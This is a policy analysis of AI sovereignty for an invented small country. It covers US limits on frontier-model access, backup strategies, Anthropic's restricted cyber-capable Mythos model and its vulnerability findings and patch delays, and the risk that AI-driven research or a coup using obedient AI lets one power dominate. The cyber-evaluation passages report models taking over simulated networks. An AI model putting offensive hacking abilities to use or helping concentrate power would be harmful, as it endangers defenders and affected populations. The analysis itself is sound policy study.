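On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI developers that expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

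The secrecy is a particular problem for foreign governments. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

Britain soon ran into the second problem. In September, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials considered them secure. The restriction also applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, which wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October, after British lobbying, the institute was again testing the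 latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has one of the world's best-funded teams for testing AI and a close alliance with Washington. Kestria has neither, so it could expect any arrangement of its own to be less permanent.

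### What each layer of control prevents

A government can control some layers of an AI system and not others, and control of each layer protects against a different failure. In each case in the table, Kestria gains control of one layer while the rest stay under foreign control.

| What Kestria controls | What this helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Physical seizure of records abroad | A foreign court orders the operator to hand over the records |
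| Jurisdiction of the operator | Direct foreign legal demands for data, or orders to stop service | The operator's own foreign suppliers withdraw |
| Chips | Loss of rented computing power | No replacements or technical support |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Loss of access to the model; changes made overnight | The model grows outdated, or contained a hidden flaw from the start |
| Updates | Hidden tampering in new versions, if engineers test them first; halted upgrades, if engineers can also write their own | Testers miss a well-hidden change |

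Storing data within the country is the most familiar sovereignty rule and the weakest of these protections. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, even if the servers are abroad. If an American firm runs the data centre outside Kestria's capital, US authorities could use a warrant to obtain the patients' records stored there. Encryption would help if only Kestria held the keys, but the model needs decrypted records to summarise them, so the operator might still see them at that point.

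The case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague shows why the operator's jurisdiction matters. After President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true if Khan was disconnected while the court kept its service. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

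Moving the court's servers to another Dutch building would not have helped, because the sanctions restricted what an American company could do for a named person. A European operator would have been less directly exposed, but it might also have hesitated to defy the sanctions if it did business in the United States.

The court could replace its email service more easily than users affected by the Fable order could replace a frontier model, because dozens of companies can run email but very few can train such a model. A cut-off has also already happened for frontier AI, whereas the French AI and Digital Council considers a large or lasting one unlikely for ordinary services such as office software. The Council does note that Adobe suspended services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order.

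A country needs both the model's weights and its own chips to be protected from a cut-off. If Kestria had the weights but ran the model on rented foreign computers, the computers' owner could still cut off the hospitals' access. If it owned chips but reached the model through the internet, an order like Lutnick's would leave the chips idle. With both, the hospitals could keep working for years, though their model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

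Control over updates is the hardest protection to buy because it depends mainly on skilled people. Kestrian engineers could compare a downloaded model's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published, which would reveal tampering during the download but not a flaw the developer had put there. To find such a flaw, they would have to test each version on realistic medical records before letting doctors use it. They could refuse a bad update, but if the supplier stopped sending good ones, they would need the skills and computing power to improve the model themselves.

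The European Union is starting to distinguish between degrees of control in its buying rules. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would assess the sovereignty and security of cloud and AI systems on four levels, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. One aim is to ensure that no supplier can shut down sensitive public services. A graded assessment is more useful to a buyer than a "sovereign" label, provided the assessors look at every layer of the system.

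### National products with foreign parts

A domestic supplier can still depend on foreign companies. One example is Lovable, a Swedish company that lets people build apps by describing them. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, report that investors value it at $6.6 billion and that Europeans often cite it as proof that they can compete in AI. But it sends its users' requests to models made by the American companies Anthropic and Google. In June it announced a roughly fivefold expansion of its use of Google's cloud, and Google's growth fund led its latest round of investment.

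European policy encourages such companies because building applications costs far less than training frontier models. Kaltheuner and Saari object that the suppliers set the price of every request and can copy any successful idea. Anthropic appears to have introduced its own app builder in April, competing with its customer. Companies could in theory move to open models once those are good enough, but contracts, financing and software built around one cloud make leaving expensive.

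The Commission's proposals would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. If officials looked only at where a company had its headquarters, they could buy a European product that would stop working if the US government restricted access to the American model inside it. They would also need to ask bidders which models and cloud services they use, and what would happen if they lost access to either.

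India's position is stronger in one respect, because an order like the one against Fable 5 would not switch off Sarvam's models. But Sarvam relies on imported Nvidia chips, so controlling the models protects India's present services better than its future progress. A fully Indian supply of advanced chips would end that reliance, but it is probably many years away.

### What a backup is worth

Some analysts favour "managed interdependence", which means using foreign AI while preparing so that no supplier's withdrawal would be a disaster. An example with invented figures shows its appeal. Suppose a foreign frontier model is worth $100 million a year to Kestria's public services, and a weaker model that Kestria could run itself is worth $70 million. Kestria would lose $30 million in value a year if it always used the weaker model.

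If there is a 10% chance each year of losing the foreign model for six months, Kestria's expected loss without a backup is $5 million a year. Having the weaker model ready to take over reduces that to $1.5 million, so the backup is worth up to $3.5 million a year. That might pay for a small team and some machines, but not for training a national model from scratch.

This calculation leaves out the value of being able to refuse a demand. If the digital tax that Kestria dropped would have raised $20 million a year, and a backup would have given ministers the confidence to keep it, the backup could pay for itself without ever being used. A country that expects threats as well as outages should therefore be willing to spend much more on a backup.

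An open-weight model is the cheapest backup because someone else has already paid to train it, but criminals can download it too. Kestria would have to maintain the machines and rehearse the switch. Greenberg Traurig warns business customers that switching models may require them to recheck how data is handled and repeat validation. A hospital that began those checks after an order arrived could not finish them in 90 minutes.

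A domestic model gives a country more control over training and local languages than an open foreign model, but costs much more. It makes most sense for a country with many speakers of a poorly served language, or for military and intelligence work where even an open foreign model seems too risky. India's plan for smaller models in particular sectors is a compromise between the two.

A second commercial supplier is easier to arrange, but it protects Kestria mainly if the two suppliers do not answer to the same government. Suppose each company has a 5% chance a year of failing for its own reasons, and each home government has a 5% chance of cutting off all its AI exports. If these events are independent, the yearly chance of being left with no supplier is:

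- with one supplier, 9.8%;
- with two suppliers from the same country, 5.2%;
- with two suppliers from different countries, 1%.

In June, a second American supplier would have been enough to keep access, because Washington restricted only Anthropic and not OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model as well. Kestria would probably have to turn to China for a frontier model from outside the United States. It could then lose American cooperation, and relying on China would carry its own risk of political pressure.

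None of these backups gives Kestria the capabilities of the best models. If attackers use frontier AI to find flaws in hospital software, defenders with a year-old model may be too slow. For such work Kestria needs continued access to frontier models, so it has to rely on someone else's promise to keep providing it.

### Making a promise of access believable

In return for assured access, Kestria might agree to secure its data centres, report misuse and stop foreign criminals from renting the model through Kestrian companies. Anthropic made a similar bargain with its own government in June. While the controls were being lifted, it offered the government early access, information about weaknesses and help with research.

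A promise of assured access has to bind the supplier's government, because a company cannot guarantee access on its own. In April 2025, Microsoft pledged to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners. But a court challenge might take months, and Anthropic complied with the June order on the evening it arrived, even though it disagreed.

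Washington's recent record makes that hard to believe. The administration disclaimed any licence requirement on 2 June, then imposed one on 12 June. The year before, it had dropped its predecessor's ranking of countries for chip exports within months. A letter from one cabinet member was enough to end access for all foreigners.

Legislation would help protect access. The Atlantic Council article argues that executive measures can be undone as easily as they are made, and calls for Congress to set rules that also bind the next administration. The Center for American Progress would let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule them. These proposals mainly address domestic abuses. Kestria would also want foreign customers to have the right to challenge an order, but Congress has less reason to grant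 this because foreigners do not vote.

A promise is most likely to fail when breaking it would be most profitable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Washington could win a concession worth $50 million by threatening Kestria's hospitals, and that breaking its word would cost American companies $10 million in lost Kestrian sales. Washington would gain by making the threat. If Kestria had a backup that preserved 70% of the service, the threat might be worth only $15 million. If breaking the promise cost American companies another $10 million in sales to neighbouring countries, keeping it would become the better choice. A backup therefore complements a promise by making it more credible, and a country without one is in the worst position to obtain a promise it can trust.

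Washington could also give up some of its power in advance by letting a neutral institution hold a copy of the model's weights, to be released to Kestria if access ended without good cause. This would be the strongest assurance and the hardest to get. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of technology that export controls cover, so the deposit might need a licence. The extra copy would also give thieves another target. And if the model proved dangerous, Kestria could go on using it after everyone else had stopped.

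A safety bargain therefore has to permit genuine emergency suspensions while discouraging false ones. It could require any suspension to apply equally to the supplier's own citizens, as happened by accident with Fable 5. It could also require the supplier's government to show its evidence within a few days to a panel that included the customer's testers, leave the previous model running, and let the suspension lapse unless the panel agreed to extend it. British testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so in June they could have judged Amazon's report quickly. These terms would limit Washington's freedom to act on secret intelligence, so it would probably accept them only from customers whose help or business it needed.

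## Whether restricting cyber-capable models protects weaker states

Two months before Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had itself restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to about 50 organisations that build or defend widely used software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had a model of similar ability. Kestria's hospitals run much of the same software, so they could benefit without using the model. But they also run local programs that nobody outside Kestria checks.

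### Why it matters who gets the model first

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. A defender then writes a patch, corrected code that every user has to install, while an attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. AI speeds up most of this work, but installing a patch can still be slow. A hospital, for example, has to check that the patch won't crash its machines and find a quiet hour to restart them.

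*A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), points out that a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Making it easier to find ways in can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI at the same pace.

Patches also help attackers, who can study what changed and work out the flaw. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that AI is cutting the time available for patching from weeks to hours.

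In an invented example, a well-staffed country gets early access to a model and Kestria does not. The model finds a software flaw on the day someone first uses it, and the software's makers need 14 days to write a patch. The well-staffed country installs patches in three days and Kestria in 30. Attackers can build an exploit one day after they get the model or see a public patch. Under a restricted release, attackers and Kestria both get the model on day 180. Local suppliers send patches privately to their customers, so attackers learn nothing from them.

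| Software and type of release | Attack possible from | Well-staffed country repaired | Kestria repaired | Days exposed, well-staffed country | Days exposed, Kestria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software, everyone gets the model at once | Day 1 | Day 17 | Day 44 | 16 | 43 |
| Shared software, restricted release | Day 15 | Day 17 | Day 44 | 2 | 29 |
| Local software, restricted release | Day 181 | Day 17 | Day 224 | 0 | 43 |

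For shared software, the restriction shortens both countries' exposure by 14 days, which is most of the well-staffed country's exposure but only a third of Kestria's. For local software, it postpones Kestria's 43 days of exposure without shortening them, because the supplier cannot start looking for flaws until attackers can. If the supplier had received the model by day 137, the hospitals would have been ready in time.

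### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They include one in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw.

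Anthropic attributes the model's hacking abilities to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Other developers are improving the same skills, so they will probably produce similar models even if they aren't trying to build a hacking tool.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. The model's count of serious flaws is therefore too high, though at the 62% rate the scan would still have found nearly 3,900.

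Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, a job that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version did so in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

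The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. This limitation is more reassuring for a large bank than for Kestria, because the test most closely resembles an attack on a small, poorly defended network.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that the company has withheld details and asks for trust. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users install the patch would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later compare with the full description to check that Anthropic has not altered it. But outsiders cannot judge how serious a flaw is until they see the details.

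### Who got access and who had to ask

Anthropic's 11 named launch partners were all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to the model. A few other countries then got access, but at first none were in the EU, according to the ESRB. British banks received the model at the end of April, Computer Weekly reports.

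On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, many of them in power, water and healthcare. They reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). EU institutions were also offered access, though not in every member state. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the EU won this offer after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later because of the June order. Most countries still had no organisation in the programme.

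The choice of partners partly explains this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the company's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access by this measure is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. But Kestria has only eight million people, so its national systems would all rank far below most of those partners.

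Those without access to Anthropic's Mythos began asking for it within days of the launch. Three Indian payment companies, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, wanted to use it to look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The Indian Express' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, said "all relevant institutions" should have such technology so that some banks did not gain an unfair advantage. He also wanted authorities to prevent misuse.

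Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, urged regulators around the world to evaluate the threat, and Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called for safeguards, according to The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?*. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities, mostly from large economies. The board is studying how financial companies can safely use frontier models for defence, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. Kestria might eventually benefit from the board's advice, but would have little influence over which questions the board studied first.

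Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, which include newer Mythos models. But a Kestrian team's access may depend on the US government as well as on the team's own qualifications, as with Britain's testers in September.

The United Nations panel sees the case as evidence that AI developers play a "decisive role" in decisions about safety and governance. It thinks the case also points indirectly to the uneven distribution of AI capabilities around the world. The panel believes that who gets access and when to disclose flaws are becoming questions of international policy, particularly for developing economies. It does not say whether Anthropic should have released the model more widely.

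### What the delay buys

Restricting access to a model protects weaker states best when the software they use updates itself. The UN panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A Kestrian nurse who uses Firefox gets those fixes free, even though no Kestrian organisation has access to the model.

There is also an economic argument for organising such work. Aldasoro and colleagues note that a company that finds a flaw in shared code gets only part of the benefit, because everyone else who uses the code becomes safer too. Companies may therefore put too little effort into finding flaws. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of the model partly corrects this for the organisations it selected.

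The length of the delay is less certain. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Some were faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview, and Aldasoro and colleagues report that it passed 71.4% of the British institute's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The institute's own April page lists Mythos Preview at 73%. OpenAI restricted a specialised cyber version of GPT-5.5, but open-weight models could eventually spread such abilities beyond any company's control.

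The institute has also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. This could be a single jump, but if it is a lasting trend, future restrictions will buy less time.

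Cost is unlikely to stop many attackers. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, and that some cheaper models could reduce this to $50 to $100. The lower figure covers only the cost of running the model, and a weaker model might fail. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) concludes that temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defences.

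### The advantage of the supplier's state

A restricted model is still available to its developer's home government. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies need to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

In the invented example, an intelligence agency that had the model from day 0 could break into Kestria's local hospital software from day 1 until day 224. The agency would have less advantage against shared software, because Anthropic's partners would be repairing flaws it might otherwise have used. The restriction therefore gives the supplier's state the greatest advantage over countries that rely on their own unchecked software. A government that replaced foreign products with national ones to gain digital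 sovereignty could become more exposed to foreign spies, at least until its engineers had comparable tools.

The reported operations targeted adversaries of the United States and are not evidence that the agency has used Mythos against a country like Kestria. But the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a small state cannot easily detect such spying. The ESRB worries more broadly that access to these models could become a source of leverage, or even a means of directly pressuring the EU's financial system.

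Kestria would gain more from a restricted release that reached its own defenders before the general public than from a release to everyone at once. Releasing the model to everyone at once would still have left Kestria's local software exposed to criminals for 43 days, and would have lengthened the exposure of its shared software from 29 days to 43. However, giving more organisations access increases the security risk, because someone could steal or misuse the model at any of them.

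Kestria could instead ask an organisation that already has the model to check its hospital software. That would keep the number of users small, but Kestria would have to show its source code to foreigners, who would learn of any flaws before it did. A regional emergency team jointly controlled by several small countries might be easier to trust. The countries could also share the cost of specialists, whom few of them could afford alone.

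### How quickly repairs arrive

The delay from restricting a model helps only if people use it to repair software, and repairs have been slow. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That figure probably understates progress, because more than 3,000 of the reports were sent without an independent check and some may describe flaws that don't exist. Anthropic may also miss repairs that projects don't announce.

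Even so, the backlog is large. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to write patches. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A patch protects a country's hospitals only once they have installed it. Anthropic counts the patches that software makers release, not the machines that have installed them, so its figures cannot be used to tell whether patches reach poorer countries later than rich ones. The evidence on this is indirect. The IMF notes that emerging and developing economies often have tighter resources, and it expects attackers to look for regions with weaker defences.

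A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey that included 130 central banks and financial authorities suggests that supervisors may struggle to help. Only two in ten regulators reported advanced use of AI, less than half the rate among financial companies, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). At the report's launch, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging markets often lack the data and skills to adopt AI. Installing patches is a different task from using AI, but both need technical staff.

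The workload is also growing. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 newly published critical flaws a day after 1 April 2026, up from about 10 a day in 2022–25. Part of the increase may reflect more software and more researchers. If a Kestrian engineer needed an hour per flaw to check whether it affected the hospitals, the country would need three or four full-time engineers for the checks alone.

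This burden is disproportionately heavy for small countries, because checking a flaw takes about as long for one hospital as for a hundred. The ESRB makes a similar point about small banks, which must pay for security tools and staff out of smaller budgets. But some of the most useful measures are fairly cheap. The AI Security Institute recommends regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, none of which requires a frontier model.

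If software makers or national computer emergency teams published how long patches take to reach machines in each country, governments could see whether patches reach weaker states more slowly, as feared, and where to send help. The figures would have to be averages, because data on individual systems would give attackers a list of targets.

### When the flaw is in the encryption

Encryption protects bank payments, software updates and patients' records, so a weakness in it can expose many systems at once. Mythos Preview found such a weakness in wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices. The weakness could have let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website, but the software's makers have since patched it.

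A patch to encryption software can be slow to reach its users. If the maker of a payment terminal or medical device has built the software into its product, it has to prepare and test its own update. Kestria cannot speed this up if the manufacturer is abroad, and it may have to replace an old device whose maker no longer exists.

Replacing an encryption method is even harder than patching a program that uses it. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, so a hospital and its laboratory might be unable to exchange results if the hospital switches before the laboratory does. The government would first have to find every system that relies on the old method, including undocumented ones that a contractor installed years ago.

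Official advice to replace encryption faster is therefore easiest to follow for states with good records of their equipment, money to replace it and engineers to test the result. Dependence on foreign technology can help here. A large cloud company could upgrade Kestria's rented services along with everyone else's, even if Kestria didn't yet have the money to upgrade the systems it runs itself. Kestria would still have to trust that the company had made the change correctly.

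Delay is also harder to make up for than with an ordinary flaw, because an attacker can copy encrypted records now and read them years later, once a way to break the encryption exists. Upgrading the hospitals' encryption after that would protect new records but not the stolen ones, and a patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life. If replacing the encryption takes years, restricting an AI model for a few months gives Kestria time to start the work but not nearly enough to finish it.

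### Which flaws are a shared problem

A flaw is a global concern when many countries run the same code, or when a failure in one country can spread to others. Flaws in Linux or a common web browser meet the first condition. A flaw in a local payment system may meet the second if foreign banks depend on that system, even if no other country runs its software. The IMF's main fear is a failure of this kind, in which attackers hit many connected institutions at once and undermine confidence in the whole financial system.

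Kestria's own hospital software meets neither condition. If attackers shut it down, patients could die, but other countries would notice little. Foreign companies would have no commercial reason to find its flaws, so Kestria would have to pay for the work or persuade someone to help.

Patching shared software addresses both concerns. One team can write a patch for the whole world, so American companies and their government have good reasons of their own to fund it. But each country must install the patch itself, and any that cannot will remain exposed after the global problem looks solved. An agreement to restrict the next model could therefore include money for patching in poorer countries and a date by which their emergency teams would get access to the model.

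## Whether it is more dangerous for advanced AI to stay concentrated or to spread

Keeping a model like Mythos Preview from criminals also keeps it from almost everyone else, which gives the few companies and governments that have it power over those that don't. If other developers catch up within months, that power is brief, but criminals soon have the same abilities. If the leading developers extend their lead, fewer people can misuse the best models, but countries like Kestria have to hope that those few people won't misuse them.

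### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models show how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best ones had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. The one-month difference is too small to establish a trend because the index's scores for individual models are imprecise. The ranges for Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open model (148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap.

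The lag is longer in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these figures may understate the gap, because a developer can use its best model internally before outsiders can test it.

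Falling costs also help followers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study that found a yearly fall of about threefold on one set of mathematics problems and 25-fold on another. This is good evidence that an ability that exists today will soon be cheap and widespread, but much weaker evidence that followers will reach the frontier, because leaders also benefit from lower costs and can spend the savings on better models.

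The leaders have an advantage in computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

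Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites are a poor measure of national computing capacity, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but the comparison is consistent with the figures for chip production and the American share of AI compute, which is above 70%. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish summary of the Horinger research, reports that Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

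The leaders also have an advantage in revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Analysts disagree about how China compares in AI. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China and a group of advanced economies they call the "G7+" as equal in AI models, but consider the G7+ dominant in chips and cloud computing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian responds to claims that China is catching up by saying that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. Qian also thinks people in Washington give too much weight to Chinese advantages that cannot replace chips, such as abundant electricity. Fears of a brain drain also look exaggerated, since of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at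 one in 2025.

### How much of the closeness comes from copying

Surprisingly, China is only months behind the United States despite having much less computing power. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may explain part of this. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's embassy has called accusations of distillation against Moonshot entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

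Heffernan also reports an estimate of distillation's effect by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, which would normally imply a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. The estimate relies on past trends in model scores, so it cannot show what any particular company did.

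If it is roughly right, the followers' position depends partly on the leaders. A developer that sells access to its model also sells answers that others can use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Blocking distillation completely could double the American lead, but a company that sold to nobody would have no revenue. A follower also cannot overtake a leader only by imitating it.

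### What happens if AI speeds up its own development

A four-month lag could become much more important if AI began doing most AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this soon. They think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

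Their main evidence is an estimate by METR. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

Suppose a leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from four months of progress to 16. If the follower instead copies each advance four months after it appears, the gap never exceeds eight months of progress. The forecast is therefore evidence that a few developers will pull away, but only if they can keep their methods secret. Lifland and colleagues doubt that they can, because they think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself.

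There are good reasons to be cautious about the dates. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the same group had just pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Also in November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models tested on real tasks from its office met the standard it expects of an employee. That is some evidence against full automation within months, although AI can speed up research long before it can replace a researcher.

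### How one country could outgrow the others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a leader in AI might gain lasting dominance without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times bigger. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more workers, such as AI systems and robots, which then produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with a formula:

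Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. In a hypothetical example, a leading bloc starts with 60% of the world's output, the rest of the world forms a second bloc with 40%, and the two do not trade or share technology. If total output starts at 100 and k is 0.001, the leading bloc initially grows at 6% a year and the other at 4%.

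| Year | Leading bloc's output | Everyone else's output | Leading bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both blocs had grown at a steady 5%, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%. The formula gives the leader infinite output soon after the last row, so it cannot describe a real economy for long. But the mechanism requires only that growth keep accelerating for long enough.

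Everyone else's output nearly triples in this example, so they need not become poorer, but they do lose power. Kestria could no longer bargain by threatening to take its business elsewhere, because its business would hardly matter to the leader.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought sees two ways the United States could overcome this. It could form a bloc with its allies, since together they already have more than half of world output. Or its output could rise as Britain's did in the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of the world economy increased eightfold. Forethought thinks a similar gain might give the United States about 70% of world output, roughly the share it would have if its output grew eightfold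 relative to everyone else's.

The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought regards as the main obstacle. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer, for example, might use an American model to design better robots and build them in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many of American companies' most profitable sales and exclude friendly democracies from trade.

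A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human would know enough to leak them. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, expect that China could steal the recipe. Both could be right at different times, because theft may be easiest just before research becomes fully automatic, while people still have access to everything. Even perfect secrecy in the laboratory would not stop others from reverse-engineering a robot they had bought.

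An economic lead might still be temporary, since the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns, especially the Sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of this energy, and the others could then not catch up even with equal technology.

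Forethought calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. The argument depends on AI that can replace both physical and mental labour, growth far beyond anything in history, and a government determined to prevent copying. It gives reason to take the possibility of permanent dominance seriously, but not to call it likely.

### A small group that nobody could remove

A democratic government might refuse to impoverish its own citizens and allies to gain dominance. Forethought considers an attempt at dominance more plausible after a coup. A small group that seized the leading country could use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and could block any trade that spread its technology.

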